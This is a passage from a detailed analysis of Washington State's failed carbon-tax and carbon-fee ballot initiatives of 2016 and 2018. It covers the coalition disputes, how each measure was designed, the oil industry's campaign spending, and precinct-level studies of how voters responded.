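The forecasts disagreed about whether the swap would lose money, but most opponents relied on the state's forecast of a loss of about $200 million a year. Climate Solutions feared that lawmakers would make up the loss by cutting schools and social services. The state Supreme Court was already holding the legislature in contempt for underfunding schools, and Johnson expected a deficit of $5 billion to $10 billion in the next two-year budget.

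Johnson also worried that once voters had cut the sales and business taxes, lawmakers would be unable to change either for years, and Republicans would have less reason to agree to new revenue in later negotiations. The harm could therefore be greater than the small revenue loss in the forecasts.

Supporters replied that lawmakers could repair the law. The state's January 2016 forecast showed a total shortfall of $914 million, more than $630 million of it in the two-year budget starting in 2019. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that by then lawmakers could amend the initiative by a simple majority, so they would have a chance to act before most of the money was lost.

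Becky Kelley, president of the Washington Environmental Council, was less hopeful. She told Storrow that lawmakers generally dislike amending initiatives, so the state often goes no further on an issue than the initiative did. A more accurate forecast could have settled how large the loss would be, but not whether lawmakers would have fixed it.

Some groups would have found an exactly revenue-neutral measure just as unacceptable. In September 2015, before any official forecast, Northwest Progressive Institute argued that the state badly needed more revenue and that neutrality was one of the last things it needed. One commenter on the institute's site suggested that Carbon Washington include a small surplus as a margin of safety. That would have addressed the worry about a deficit without satisfying people who wanted a large new source of public money.

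### No money for clean energy, communities or workers

Climate Solutions accepted that the tax would encourage people to use cleaner energy, but did not think a price alone would do so fast enough. Johnson doubted that private investors would move quickly while oil and gas remained so profitable. Sightline thought they would. It estimated that utilities in the Pacific Northwest were already investing about $4 billion a year, and expected the tax to shift much of that from fossil fuels to wind, solar power and efficiency. It also pointed out that the initiative left lawmakers free to pay for clean energy in another way.

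That freedom was less useful in Washington than it sounds. Northwest Progressive Institute pointed to the Vancouver area in British Columbia, where voters had recently refused to raise local taxes for public transport. The province had no carbon revenue to use instead because it was returning that money through tax cuts. Mangaliman also wrote that there was "no magical pot of money" for these investments. The critics' case was stronger for public transport than for wind farms, since Sightline itself made an exception for public transport.

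Part of the case for spending in particular communities was that a tax credit cannot meet some needs. A writer for The Urbanist noted that people in South Park, a polluted part of Seattle, could expect to live 11 fewer years than people in wealthy Laurelhurst, and that a rebate would not clean the air there. Rebecca Saldaña, the director of Puget Sound Sage, told OPB that a one-point cut in the sales tax did little for people with hardly any money to spend. Leaders of Front and Centered liked the credit for working families, but thought a flat sales-tax cut treated everyone the same, which they did not consider equity.

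Sightline agreed with much of this but doubted that the usual alternative, spending carbon revenue on projects in disadvantaged areas, would work. California sends a quarter of its carbon revenue to such projects. Sightline had studied that method for Oregon and expected similar results in Washington, where most low-income families and people of color live outside the areas that would qualify. Dropping the sales-tax cut to pay for these projects could leave hundreds of thousands of poorer households worse off. The Alliance's draft would also have set the working families' credit at 20 percent of the federal credit instead of 25 percent, which would have cost some families hundreds of dollars a year.

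The unions wanted support for workers who lost their jobs, and the Alliance's draft included a fund to replace income and pay for retraining. Initiative 732 had no such fund. Sightline thought this was excusable because refinery workers were few, skilled and well paid. It also cited modeling for Oregon and British Columbia in which the biggest job losses were in shops, restaurants and other services. It thought a better criticism was that the initiative failed to help Black and Latino workers, who already had higher unemployment.

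Sightline's reply may be right about the number of jobs, but it doesn't address part of the unions' concern. A refinery worker who loses a well-paid job is unlikely to find another like it nearby, and a union exists to protect its members even when other people are worse off. But some labor complaints would have applied to any carbon price. A representative of the operating engineers' union told Aldern that members who drove more than an hour to work could not afford another 25 cents a gallon. The Alliance's plan would also have raised the price they paid for gasoline.

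### Fair procedure or a fair result

OneAmerica complained that Carbon Washington had written the initiative without meaningful input from communities of color or low-income people. Sarra Tekola, an activist who joined a protest outside the group's office, told Seattle Weekly that Bauman had consulted economists and lawyers but not the community. Front and Centered also wanted these communities to have a continuing role in overseeing the policy. The Alliance, by contrast, had gone on a listening tour of more than ten cities, according to *I-732 kowtows to polluters, disrespects communities of color*, an opponent's article in The Seattle Globalist.

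Carbon Washington had no good answer to the complaint about drafting. Sightline thought the initiative clearly failed on this point, although it considered the demand for oversight less important because a simple tax needs no committee to run it. Its defense of the measure was based on the results, mainly how much low-income working families would gain.

Front and Centered's principles support both sides of this argument, since they call for a full role in the drafting as well as protection from the costs. Initiative 732 failed to offer that role but did a good deal to protect against the costs. Sightline concluded that factual analysis could not settle which mattered more, because people disagree about whether justice depends on who makes the decision or on who gains and loses from it.

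In August 2016, Front and Centered began publishing a series of articles to explain its principles and dispute some of Sightline's conclusions, and Sightline recommended the series to its readers. Mangaliman took up the argument in October, saying that a tax rebate does not give a mother a bus to catch to work or train someone for a clean energy job. Mangaliman also thought it unwise to fund help for poor families from carbon revenue, which has to shrink as emissions fall. The initiative tied its credit to the federal credit and not to carbon revenue, so payments would not have fallen automatically, but the state would eventually have had to find the money elsewhere.

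Consultation has practical as well as moral value, since people who know a community can spot problems that outsiders miss. In 2015, the Alliance pointed out that low-income people without children would gain far less from the tax credit. A year later, Sightline named the lack of help for low-income households that didn't receive the credit as one of the initiative's real faults. If Carbon Washington had consulted critics while it could still change the text, they might have persuaded it to address this problem.

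Some people of color supported the measure. Jason Puracal, a former Carbon Washington employee, and two other supporters of color argued in Crosscut's *Tax carbon polluters, not working families* (2016) that voters should pass the initiative and then do more for environmental justice. Puracal told The Seattle Globalist, in *Environmental groups split over racial, economic equity in I-732*, that large coalitions struggled to agree on how to divide the money, and he asked when the next realistic chance to pass a law would come.

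The Alliance's groups had not always insisted on their principles either. In 2015 they supported Inslee's bill, although Mazza judged that it fell well short of those principles. It had little money for affordable housing and no significant funds for green jobs or renewable energy. Mazza acknowledged that a bill written to pass the legislature would look different from a measure written for voters. Still, Carbon Washington's supporters could reasonably ask why the groups would accept a compromise from a friendly governor but not from volunteers.

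### Republican votes or a united left

Bauman believed that Republicans would never accept a climate policy full of new spending on Democratic priorities, but that some might accept a carbon tax that paid for cuts to other taxes. Small told Storrow that he would love to live in a country where that was true, but that large parts of the Republican Party did not believe in climate change. The Northwest Progressive Institute argued more sharply that conservatives already wanted lower taxes, so they would not accept a new tax to get them.

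The early evidence favored the critics. Joe Fitzgibbon, the Democrat who chaired the House environmental committee, had told Carbon Washington from the start that he would take its proposal seriously if it could find a single Republican senator to back it. None had by the time the 2016 session began. The Republican chair of the Senate's energy committee, Doug Ericksen, said the tax would drive away manufacturers. By October three Republican senators had endorsed the initiative, and Washington Policy Center named Mark Miloscia and Joe Fain among the initiative's supporters. The legislative session had ended in March, so the endorsements came too late to win the serious consideration Fitzgibbon had offered.

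Kyle Murphy, who co-directed the Yes campaign, told Aldern that the critics had misunderstood the design. He said Carbon Washington had made the tax revenue-neutral to keep it simple and to avoid raising taxes on poorer families, and he called Republican support "a side dish." His account is hard to reconcile with Bauman's statements, but other members of the group may well have shared it. Bauman was partly right about conservatives. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor later found that conservatives preferred the 2016 tax swap to the 2018 spending measure, while liberals preferred the spending measure.

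The Alliance wanted to unite the left and raise its turnout by promising investments those voters cared about. Mazza sympathized with such spending but worried about "strategic hubris." He expected opponents to tell suburban and rural voters that Seattle liberals were taxing their gasoline to pay for another social program. In April 2014, a tax increase for buses had won two to one in Seattle but lost in King County as a whole by eight percentage points, because suburban voters saw little benefit to themselves. A carbon measure would need a huge margin in King County to offset losses in the more conservative east of the state.

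Cliff Mass, a Seattle weather scientist who supported Initiative 732, had another reason to avoid this strategy. He wanted Washington to set other states an example of bipartisan climate policy, and did not think a law passed by one party with a massive vote from King County would do that.

Both sides had polls to support them. In late 2014, 54 percent of likely voters favored a revenue-neutral carbon tax and 33 percent opposed it. In September 2015, Northwest Progressive Institute found that 55 percent supported a cap-and-trade system that would fund schools and transport, and 43 percent opposed it. The results were too similar to show which strategy would work better, and the pollsters had described each policy in appealing terms instead of ballot language. Support for the actual wording of Initiative 732 was much lower, at 39 percent.

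### Bauman's remarks and the loss of trust

In the fall of 2015, Bauman told The New York Times that he was increasingly convinced "the path to climate action is through the Republican Party." He thought campaigners could overcome the obstacles on the right with time and effort, but not those on the left, where he saw an insistence on using every policy to expand government and "a willingness to use race and class as political weapons."

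He needed the help of the people he was talking about. The Labor Council's news site quoted his remarks when it reported the vote to oppose the initiative. It also quoted a resolution by the state's Machinists' union that called for unity instead of "partisan bickering." Northwest Progressive Institute said Carbon Washington was needlessly alienating progressives. Mangaliman was still quoting the line about race and class in the last weeks of the campaign.

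OneAmerica and Got Green had already opposed the initiative in June, so the remarks did not cause the split, but they probably made it harder to mend. Groups that felt excluded from the drafting could have blamed haste or inexperience, but now the initiative's best-known supporter seemed to be dismissing their concerns as a tactic.

Carbon Washington's supporters had their own reasons to distrust the Alliance. Mazza had reported in April 2015 that environmental groups were working against the initiative, and the June memo came only weeks after the joint statement. Some supporters decided that the Alliance just wanted control. One Sightline reader argued that the Alliance's members objected mainly because they had not started the campaign and could not run it.

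The December offer is evidence against the crudest form of this theory, since the established groups were prepared to give Carbon Washington an equal say. But they made the offer only after Carbon Washington had collected enough signatures to go ahead without them. Mazza thought the petition drive had finally got them to commit to a 2016 measure, after months of hesitation over the polls.

When the Alliance proposed a carbon fee in 2018, Bauman himself had to decide how to treat an ally's flawed measure. He and Joe Ryan, his former co-chair, wrote about the fee in The Seattle Times. In Stand-Up Economist's *Seattle Times op-ed on I-1631 carbon fee*, Bauman said he had done "a good deal of soul-searching" about when climate activists should express concern about climate action.

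## Initiative 1631 and the oil industry's campaign against it

The Alliance's members had complained that a few economists wrote Initiative 732 and then asked everyone else to support it. For their own measure, they brought the groups together before working out the policy. Roberts (2018), in *Washington votes no on a carbon tax — again*, reported that the drafting took more than a year after the 2016 defeat and that every member group had a say. Jeff Johnson of the Labor Council sat on the Alliance's governing board. According to High Country News, the designers included KC Golden of Climate Solutions, Front and Centered's director Aiko Schaefer, health workers, and leaders from nearly two dozen tribal nations. The Nature Conservancy, a large conservation charity that had not backed Initiative 732, also helped draft the measure.

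The Alliance filed the text for the November ballot on March 13, 2018, the same year another carbon-tax bill from Governor Inslee failed in the legislature.

### The fee and its exemptions

The fee would have started at $15 a tonne on January 1, 2020, and risen by $2 a year plus inflation. The $2 increases would have stopped once the state met its 2035 emissions target, a quarter below the 1990 level, and was on course for its 2050 target. Before inflation, the fee would have started well below Initiative 732's tax and caught up with it by 2035.

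| Price per tonne | Initiative 732 | Initiative 1631 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $27 | $15 |
| 2025 | $32 | $25 |
| 2030 | $38 | $35 |
| 2035 | $45 | $45 |

With a lower price for most of that time, the measure relied on its spending to cut emissions. Inslee told Roberts it was "an investment vehicle much more than a price signal."

Washington House Office of Program Research's *Summary of Initiative 1631* (2018) lists exemptions from the fee for aircraft and ship fuel, farm diesel, exported fuel, and factories in industries that use a lot of energy and compete with producers elsewhere. Fuel for power stations was also exempt, but only because the fee applied to the electricity instead. Coal plants were exempt if they were already legally required to close or meet emissions standards by the end of 2025. In *Voters might decide whether to make polluters pay a new fee*, the Everett Herald expected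 Boeing and the TransAlta coal plant to escape the fee.

Even with these exemptions, Roberts expected the fee to cover about 80 percent of the state's emissions eventually. The state forecast revenue of $2.3 billion over the first five fiscal years, not much more than Initiative 732's tax would have raised in one year. According to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *I-1631 Reducing Pollution*, electric and gas utilities could keep up to 100 percent of what they owed if they spent it on a clean-energy plan that regulators had approved.

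### Where the money would have gone

*Initiative Measure No. 1631* (2018) divided the spending among three funds:

- 70 percent for clean air and energy, including wind and solar power, efficient buildings, public transport, electric vehicles and storing carbon in forests and soils.
- 25 percent for water and forests, including flood control and protection against wildfires.
- 5 percent for communities, including wildfire preparation, climate education in schools and moving tribal communities away from rising water.

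At least 35 percent of the total also had to benefit tribal lands and areas where pollution and poverty were worst, and at least 10 percent had to pay for projects inside those areas. Another 10 percent was for projects that a tribe had formally endorsed.

Initiative 1631 would have required the state to set up a reserve of at least $50 million for fossil fuel workers within four years and refill it annually. The money could have covered full wages, health benefits and pension contributions for workers who lost their jobs within five years of retirement, and up to two years of retraining costs for others.

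Initiative 1631 promised poorer households less than they would have received under Initiative 732. At least 15 percent of its energy fund, or 10.5 percent of all spending, had to go toward lowering their energy costs, for example through help with bills, better transit or home insulation. On the state's forecast, that minimum came to about $240 million over five years, while Initiative 732 would have paid low-income workers $279 million in a single year. Initiative 1631 also required enough spending to offset any rise in poorer people's energy costs, so the amount might have been higher, but families could not work out in advance what they would get.

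The measure could not send people checks because Washington law requires the state to spend money from a fee on the purpose for which it was collected. Nick Abraham, a spokesman for the Yes campaign, told Roberts that using the money for rebates or a sales-tax cut would be illegal.

Calling the charge a fee helped on the ballot. The official title said the measure "concerns pollution," while Initiative 732's had said it concerned taxes. Business opponents challenged the wording in court. Roberts reported that they lost, but Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 1631, Carbon Emissions Fee Measure (2018)* says the court ordered changes. Either way, the word "tax" stayed off the ballot. Roberts had hoped voters would read about the benefits before the cost, but the final description mentioned the fees first.

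### Who would have decided

A board with 15 voting members would have approved the projects. The governor would have appointed a full-time chair and four at-large members, one of them from a tribe and one to represent vulnerable communities. Four seats were for the elected commissioner of public lands and the heads of three state agencies. The other six were for the co-chairs of three advisory panels:

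- The panel on clean air and energy had one co-chair from business and one from labor.
- The panel on water and forests had a tribal leader and an environmentalist.
- The panel on environmental and economic justice had a tribal leader and a representative of vulnerable communities outside tribal lands.

The tribes were therefore sure of at least three votes. They also gained a right to formal consultation on any project that directly affected their lands or traditional fishing areas. On tribal lands, the aim was "free, prior, and informed consent." If the board funded a project there without consulting the tribe, the tribe could have the work stopped until the board consulted it.

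### Old objections and new attacks

| Objection to Initiative 732 | Answer in Initiative 1631 | Attack on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tax might not meet the state's targets | The fee rises until the state meets them | Prices rise every year "with no cap" |
| Every manufacturer gets a tax cut, whether it needs one or not | Only industries at risk from outside competition are exempt | The biggest polluters pay nothing |
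| No money for clean energy, communities or workers | All the revenue goes to projects and support programs | Households get no rebate |
| The tax cuts might leave a hole in the budget | No tax cuts | A "$2.3 billion energy tax" |
| Economists wrote it without the communities most affected | A coalition writes it and its constituencies get seats on the board | An unelected board controls billions |

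Critics had faulted Initiative 732 for lacking a cap on emissions, but the Alliance's measure had no cap either. It would also have stopped the state from enforcing the Clean Air Rule, the 2016 regulation that capped large polluters' emissions, unless a court struck down the fee. Losing the rule mattered less because a judge had already ruled in December 2017 that the state had exceeded its authority in adopting it.

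The exemptions gave opponents their best argument. Robert Allendorfer, manager of BP's Cherry Point refinery, told lawmakers that six of the state's ten largest stationary sources of emissions would not pay the fee. In the official voters' guide, opponents dropped "stationary" and referred to six of the "top 10 carbon emitters." The omission matters because transportation produced 43 percent of the state's emissions, according to E&P's *Oil Industry Outspends Billionaires*, and the fee applied to most road fuel.

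Still, the complaint had some force. The Alliance wanted to keep factories from moving to states with no carbon price, but a factory that pays nothing for its emissions has no new reason to cut them. Initiative 732 would have charged the same factory for its carbon and lowered its other taxes, so the factory would still have had a reason to cut emissions.

The attack on the board was partly fair. Only one of its 15 voting members, the lands commissioner, would have held elected office. Lawmakers would have had to appropriate the money, but the board would have had the final say on individual projects. The board also had until January 1, 2020, the day the fee was to begin, to approve its first plan for the energy fund, so voters could not see how it would spend the money. The Tri-City Herald recommended a No vote, saying it would not encourage "such blind faith in government."

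The voters' guide also included the misleading claim that nothing required the board to spend money specifically on reducing greenhouse gases. Projects in the largest fund had to produce verifiable cuts in emissions or help workers and poorer people through the transition, and the spending plan had to cut the state's emissions by at least 20 million tonnes by 2035.

Opponents told voters that the fee would cost households hundreds of dollars a year. At $15 a tonne, the fee would have added about 13 cents to a gallon of gasoline, or roughly $70 a year for a typical car, rising to about $205 by 2035 before inflation. The claim was exaggerated for the first few years, but reasonable for later ones or for a family with several cars. Initiative 732 would have offset part of the cost with a lower sales tax.

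### Who changed sides

Most of the groups that had opposed or declined to support Initiative 732 endorsed Initiative 1631, including Front and Centered, OneAmerica, the Sierra Club, the Washington Environmental Council, Climate Solutions and the state Democratic Party. Inslee campaigned and raised money for it. Audubon Washington, which had supported the 2016 tax, also backed the fee.

Carbon Washington also endorsed Initiative 1631. The Carbon Tax Center, an advocacy group that sympathized with Initiative 732, said that Carbon Washington "campaigned strongly" for the fee. In 2016 Carbon Washington had asked the Alliance's members to support a carbon price that they would have designed differently, and in 2018 it supported such a price itself. Some of the people behind Initiative 732 were less enthusiastic. Roberts reported that they complained a victory for the left in Washington State would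 be a poor model for Congress, where a climate law would probably need Republican votes.

Cliff Mass, the weather scientist who had supported Initiative 732, helped write the official argument against the fee. Mass (2018) thought 14 cents a gallon was too little to change what people drove. He also accused the Alliance, the unions and the Sierra Club of opposing the earlier tax because they "did not gain access to the money." The Alliance's groups did want control over spending, but for purposes they had defended for years, and much of the money would have gone to public agencies, tribes and private companies.

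The Alliance did not fully unite labor. Several unions endorsed the measure, including large locals of health care and grocery workers, but the head of the state's building trades council signed the argument against it. *Washington NO on 1631* (Wolf, 2018), a bulletin of news clips for BP staff, included an op-ed by Steve Pendergrass, president of the regional Iron Workers council. Pendergrass expected the fee to drive away industrial employers and raise his members' fuel bills.

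The coalition was more successful with businesses and tribes. By mid-October nearly 360 businesses and organizations had endorsed the measure, including Microsoft, Expedia and the outdoor-equipment retailer REI, which reported the figure (REI, 2018). That month the leaders of the Quinault, Samish and Lower Elwha Klallam tribes spoke at or joined a rally for the measure, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Senior Fellow Dave Archambault II Headlines Climate Action Rally* (2018).

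### The most expensive initiative campaign in the state's history

The Western States Petroleum Association, an oil industry trade group, sponsored the main opposition committee. According to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission, the state's campaign-finance regulator, the committee registered on April 25, 2018, six weeks after the Alliance filed the initiative's text, and had received $22.1 million by its mid-October report. By the end of the campaign, opponents had raised $31.6 million and supporters $16.4 million. The previous record for opposing an initiative was $24 million, which food and agriculture companies spent in 2013 to defeat a labeling rule for genetically engineered food.

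| Largest donors against | Amount | Largest donors for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP America | $13.1 million | The Nature Conservancy | $3.6 million |
| Phillips 66 | $7.2 million | League of Conservation Voters | $1.4 million |
| Andeavor | $6.1 million | Bill Gates | $1.0 million |
| American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers | $1.3 million | Michael Bloomberg | $1.0 million |
| U.S. Oil and Refining | $0.6 million | Craig McKibben | $0.5 million |
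| **All donors** | **$31.6 million** | **All donors** | **$16.4 million** |

Four refining companies gave about $27 million, or 85 percent of the opposition's money. But the No campaign talked mostly about families, farmers and small businesses. DeSmog's *Backed by Big Oil, Opponents of Washington’s Proposed Carbon Fee* (2018) reported that the campaign had also claimed the support of Latino businesses that denied backing it.

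BP said it favored a well-designed carbon price and objected to this one because of the exemptions. That may have been sincere, but BP also had a direct interest in the outcome, because the fee would have applied to the fuel its refinery burned and the gasoline it sold in the state.

Supporters presented the vote as "Washington vs. Big Oil" and stretched some claims of their own. They promised 41,000 jobs, apparently relying on a study by the economist Robert Pollin and colleagues. As Roberts described it, the study estimated about 40,000 jobs a year from investment large enough to put the state on course to stabilize the climate, not from the investment this fee would have funded. Supporters also talked about making oil companies pay, though the companies would probably have passed much of the cost on to drivers.

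Voters rejected the measure by 56.56 to 43.44 percent, although advertising was only one possible reason.

### How much each side spent in 2016

Published figures for Initiative 732 differ on which side had more money. Sightline Institute's *I-1631 Didn’t Pass, but Neither Do Most of Voters’ Tax or Fee* (2018) says manufacturers raised more than $3 million against the tax and supporters raised less than $1.5 million. But by mid-October 2016, supporters had raised $1.3 million and the formal opposition campaign about $322,000.

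Both sets of figures can be right only if opponents raised around $2.7 million in the last few weeks while supporters raised less than $200,000. Businesses may have given heavily at the end, or Sightline may have swapped the two totals. The campaigns' final reports to the Public Disclosure Commission could settle the question. Either way, the opposition in 2016 had roughly a tenth of the money it had in 2018, or less.

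### Why the oil industry fought the second measure

Eos' *Carbon Tax Initiative Fails in Washington State* names American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers, the refiners' national trade group, as a top contributor to the campaign against Initiative 732. The Association of Washington Business and the Northwest Pulp & Paper Association sponsored that campaign, and the Western States Petroleum Association did not lead it. The petroleum association's absence does not imply that it approved of the tax, since it may have decided that the tax would lose without its help.

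The use of the revenue explains the change better than the price does, because Initiative 732 would have charged more per tonne until about 2035. Initiative 732's tax cut for manufacturers would presumably have included refiners. Initiative 1631 gave refiners nothing comparable and would have spent part of their payments on electric vehicles, charging stations and public transport, all of which reduce demand for gasoline. Drew Keeling, a reader who commented on the Carbon Tax Center's article, also suggested that oil companies might prefer a revenue-neutral tax because it falls more heavily on coal, is easier to plan for and weakens the case for regulation.

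The Alliance's exemptions probably mattered too, because they gave some likely opponents less reason to fight the measure. Pulp mills had good reason to oppose the 2016 tax, and their trade association helped sponsor the campaign against it. In 2018 many mills would not have had to pay the fee, and the association no longer sponsored the opposition. Oil companies were the largest group still facing the fee.

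Finally, Initiative 1631 looked more likely to pass than Initiative 732, which had weak polls and a divided left, so its opponents could defeat it without spending much. Initiative 1631 had the support of the governor, most of the environmental movement and several rich donors, and an early October poll put it ahead by 50 to 36 percent. The breadth of the coalition was clear from the start, but the poll came too late to explain why the oil companies got involved, since Andeavor alone had given more than $1.7 million by early August, according to clippings in the files of BP (2018). Abraham argued that the industry would not be spending $20 million unless it was worried about losing.

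These explanations are inferences from what the companies did and stood to lose. They are hard to separate because the spending that threatened the oil industry also held the coalition together. Bauman thought the industry should not rely on winning every time. In Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time*, he said he had advised businesses, including the petroleum association, to propose a carbon policy they could support before voters passed one that businesses disliked.

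## What the two votes show about voters

Initiative 732 won 40.75 percent of the vote in 2016, and Initiative 1631 won 43.44 percent in 2018. The second measure had the support of the governor and most of the environmental movement, and a much larger campaign fund, yet it did only 2.7 points better. Both lost in a liberal state that gave Hillary Clinton her tenth-highest vote share in 2016, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy (2019).

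Eos reported that in an early count in 2016, Initiative 732 had a majority only in King County, which includes Seattle. Mazza had thought a huge margin there was essential.

Counties contain very different neighborhoods, so the most detailed study of the two votes used precincts, the small areas in which the state counts ballots. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, analyzed 6,038 precincts, home to 85 percent of the state's population. They left out precincts with very few voters and those whose boundaries had changed between the votes. The detailed figures come from this working paper. The abstract of the journal version, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023), confirms some of its findings, changes one and leaves out another.

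### Ideology and the differences between precincts

Anderson and colleagues measured each precinct's ideology from its votes on 12 other statewide ballot measures in 2016 and 2018. The subjects included gun control, the minimum wage, police use of deadly force and grocery taxes. Precincts that leaned left on one measure usually leaned left on the rest. The researchers used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to turn this pattern into a single score, from 0 for the most liberal precinct to 1 for the most conservative.

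The score alone accounted for 91.4 percent of the variation in support for the carbon measures, though the journal abstract gives 90 percent. Predicted support was 67 percentage points lower in the most conservative precinct than in the most liberal one in 2016, and 95 points lower in 2018.

Party was a slightly worse predictor, with the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote accounting for 87 percent of the variation. When the researchers combined party, ideology and census data, the estimated effect of party shrank to about a fifth of its earlier size, while the effect of ideology stayed large. Among precincts that gave Donald Trump the same share of the vote, those more supportive of gun control and a higher minimum wage were probably also more supportive of a carbon price.

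The ideology score partly reflects voters' views on environmental policy and taxes, which are closely related to the carbon vote it is supposed to explain. Four of the 12 measures concerned a tax on oil pipelines, a subsidy for clean cars, and taxes on groceries and dental plans. But votes on guns and wages also helped to predict the carbon vote, so the result does not depend entirely on this overlap.

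The 91 percent figure also describes precincts, and individuals are much harder to predict. In a national survey in November 2018, the same researchers scored people's ideology from their answers to 53 policy questions. That score accounted for only 28 percent of the variation in individual support for Initiative 1631. A precinct's result combines hundreds of votes, which averages out much of the difference between like-minded neighbors.

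Ideology can explain why some precincts supported the measures more than others without explaining why the measures lost. If an unpopular ballot title had reduced support for Initiative 732 by five points in every precinct, liberal precincts would still have been ahead of conservative ones by the same margin, and ideology would still have accounted for the same share of the variation. The 91 percent figure is therefore compatible with large effects from the campaign, the policy's design or the opposition of environmental groups, provided those effects were similar across the state.

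### Why more liberal votes would not have been enough

To compare the two measures, Anderson and colleagues sorted precincts by their Republican vote in the 2016 presidential election and divided them into ten groups with equal numbers of votes cast on the carbon measure. In the most liberal group, Initiative 1631 did 12.5 points better than Initiative 732.

The gains were much smaller elsewhere. The six more liberal tenths gained about 5.6 points on average, which added 3.35 points to the statewide result. The four more conservative tenths lost about 1.7 points on average, which subtracted 0.66 points and left a net gain of 2.7 points.

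The most liberal precincts did move sharply toward the fee, as the Alliance had hoped. Anderson and colleagues calculated what would have happened if all six liberal tenths had moved as far:

- A gain of 12.5 points across six-tenths of the vote adds 7.5 points to the statewide result.
- Subtracting the 0.7 points lost among conservatives leaves 6.8 points.
- Adding 6.8 points to Initiative 732's 40.8 percent gives 47.6 percent.

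Even if support in the conservative precincts had not changed, the fee would still have lost, with only 48.3 percent of the vote. To win, it needed an average gain of about 16.5 points across the liberal tenths of precincts, a third more than it gained in the most liberal tenth.

This calculation uses the gain the fee made in a campaign where opponents outspent supporters two to one, so it is not a forecast. Supporters might have gained more in a quieter year. But it suggests that mobilizing the left was a hard way to win, because the Alliance needed many voters in moderate suburbs and towns.

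Anderson and colleagues concluded that liberals preferred the green-spending policy and conservatives preferred the revenue-neutral one. The voting pattern fits their conclusion, but much else changed between the two elections. The 2018 fee had a lower price in its early years and a more favorable ballot title, and the electorate was different because there was no presidential race that year.

The endorsements had also changed. A liberal voter in Seattle might have switched from No to Yes because the fee would pay for clean energy, or because the Sierra Club and the state Democratic Party now supported a carbon price. Either reason would produce a large gain in the most liberal precincts, so comparing the two elections cannot separate their effects.

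### Energy costs and the average voter

Ideology did little to explain why the average precinct voted No, so Anderson and colleagues also looked at cost. The price in each measure averaged about $50 a tonne over time. They used federal data on emissions from cars and homes, together with the share of commuters who drove and the size of homes in each precinct, to estimate that people would pay $266 each a year before any tax cuts or rebates.

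Voters would have paid less than that at first. The same method gives about $133 at Initiative 732's second-year price and $80 at Initiative 1631's starting price.

The estimated cost varied little from place to place, with a standard deviation of only $35. But precincts with higher estimated costs were less supportive, even after the researchers controlled for ideology, party, income, age, race, education, industry and county. They used this relationship to put a dollar value on the other parts of each policy.

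The method starts with the log-odds of support, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the share of a precinct voting Yes. The log-odds are zero when a precinct splits evenly and negative when most voters choose No. Anderson and colleagues estimated that each extra $1,000 of yearly cost lowered the log-odds by 1.15. At support levels near the 2016 result, an extra $100 would therefore have reduced support by a little under three percentage points.

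Dividing a precinct's log-odds by 0.00115 converts them into dollars. The statewide vote in 2016 gives log-odds of ln(0.4075/0.5925), or −0.374, which converts to about −$325. The average voter was as opposed to Initiative 732 as someone who was otherwise indifferent but had to pay $325 a year for it. The researchers did the calculation for each precinct and averaged the results, which gave slightly larger figures.

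| Average value to voters, per year | Initiative 732 | Initiative 1631 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher energy costs | −$266 | −$266 |
| Ideology, relative to the average precinct | −$1 | +$3 |
| Everything else | −$80 | +$16 |
| **Total** | **−$347** | **−$247** |

On these estimates, voters gave almost no credit for how the carbon revenue would be used. The "Everything else" row combines the policy's benefits with the effects of demographics and location, but a negative value is still striking for a measure that would have cut the sales tax. Anderson and colleagues suggested that people did not trust the state to give the money back. Some voters may also have known little about the tax cuts, or heard from the initiative's critics on the left that the cuts would hurt schools.

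Cost was less decisive than the table suggests. The ideology row is close to zero because the researchers measured ideology relative to the average Washington precinct, so the table cannot show whether the state as a whole was too conservative for a carbon price. Removing the $266 from the statewide results raises support to about 51 percent for Initiative 1631 but only about 48 percent for Initiative 732, so by that calculation the 2016 measure would have narrowly lost even if it had cost nobody anything.

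The dollar values also depend on the assumption that people who drive to work or live in large homes differ from otherwise similar voters only in what they would pay. The researchers warned that the values would change if they had missed some other reason for these voters' opposition. They called cost pivotal for the average precinct in their working paper, but wrote more cautiously in the journal abstract that it can "partly" explain voters' opposition.

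### Commuters, jobs and race

A smaller study reached a similar conclusion about cost using a weaker method. In *The Economics and Politics of Carbon Taxes and Regulations*, Reed, O'Reilly and Hall (2019) looked at the vote on Initiative 732 in 491 zip codes. They used LASSO, a technique that drops variables that add little to a prediction, to reduce about 50 census variables to 17. Those 17, together with measures of household carbon emissions and climate risk, accounted for 78 percent of the variation in support.

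Support was higher where more people took public transport to work. It was lower in places with longer commutes, higher household emissions and more jobs in farming, transportation and government. Reed and colleagues thought government workers might have worried about public budgets. More surprisingly, support was also lower in the places that stood to lose most from climate change.

The study deliberately left out party and ideology because the split over the initiative had not followed party lines. The omission makes its results hard to interpret, since farming areas with long commutes are often conservative and people there may have disliked the tax for political reasons. When Anderson and colleagues controlled for ideology, they found less support in places where more people drove to work, but long drives did not reduce support more than short ones.

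Reed and colleagues said they aimed to describe the electorate, not to identify causes. At least one of their results may also be a misprint. In three of their four models, support for the tax was higher in places with more military personnel, but in the fourth it was lower by almost exactly the same amount. They explained the reversal another way, but a stray minus sign would be a simpler explanation.

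Some findings in the two studies are also awkward for both sides of the argument about race. Reed and colleagues found that Initiative 732, which justice groups had opposed, did better in more diverse zip codes, with support about two points lower for every ten-point increase in the white share of the population. Anderson and colleagues reported that Initiative 1631, which those groups helped write, tended to do worse than Initiative 732 in precincts with more Asian and Pacific Islander residents.

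Neither result shows how people of color voted. Support for a tax in a diverse zip code may come from its white residents or reflect its location in Seattle. In the national survey of individuals, Asian respondents were 13 points more likely, and Black respondents 8 points more likely, than white respondents of similar ideology to support Initiative 1631. But the vote was hypothetical for respondents in most states, and the survey did not cover Initiative 732.

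### Forecasts for other states

Anderson and colleagues used the Washington results to predict how other states would have voted. They relied on party and census data because other states had not voted on the 12 measures used in their ideology score. In the working paper, they predicted that no other state would have passed Initiative 732. Predicted support was highest in Hawaii (47.3 percent), New York (46.8 percent) and California (46.5 percent).

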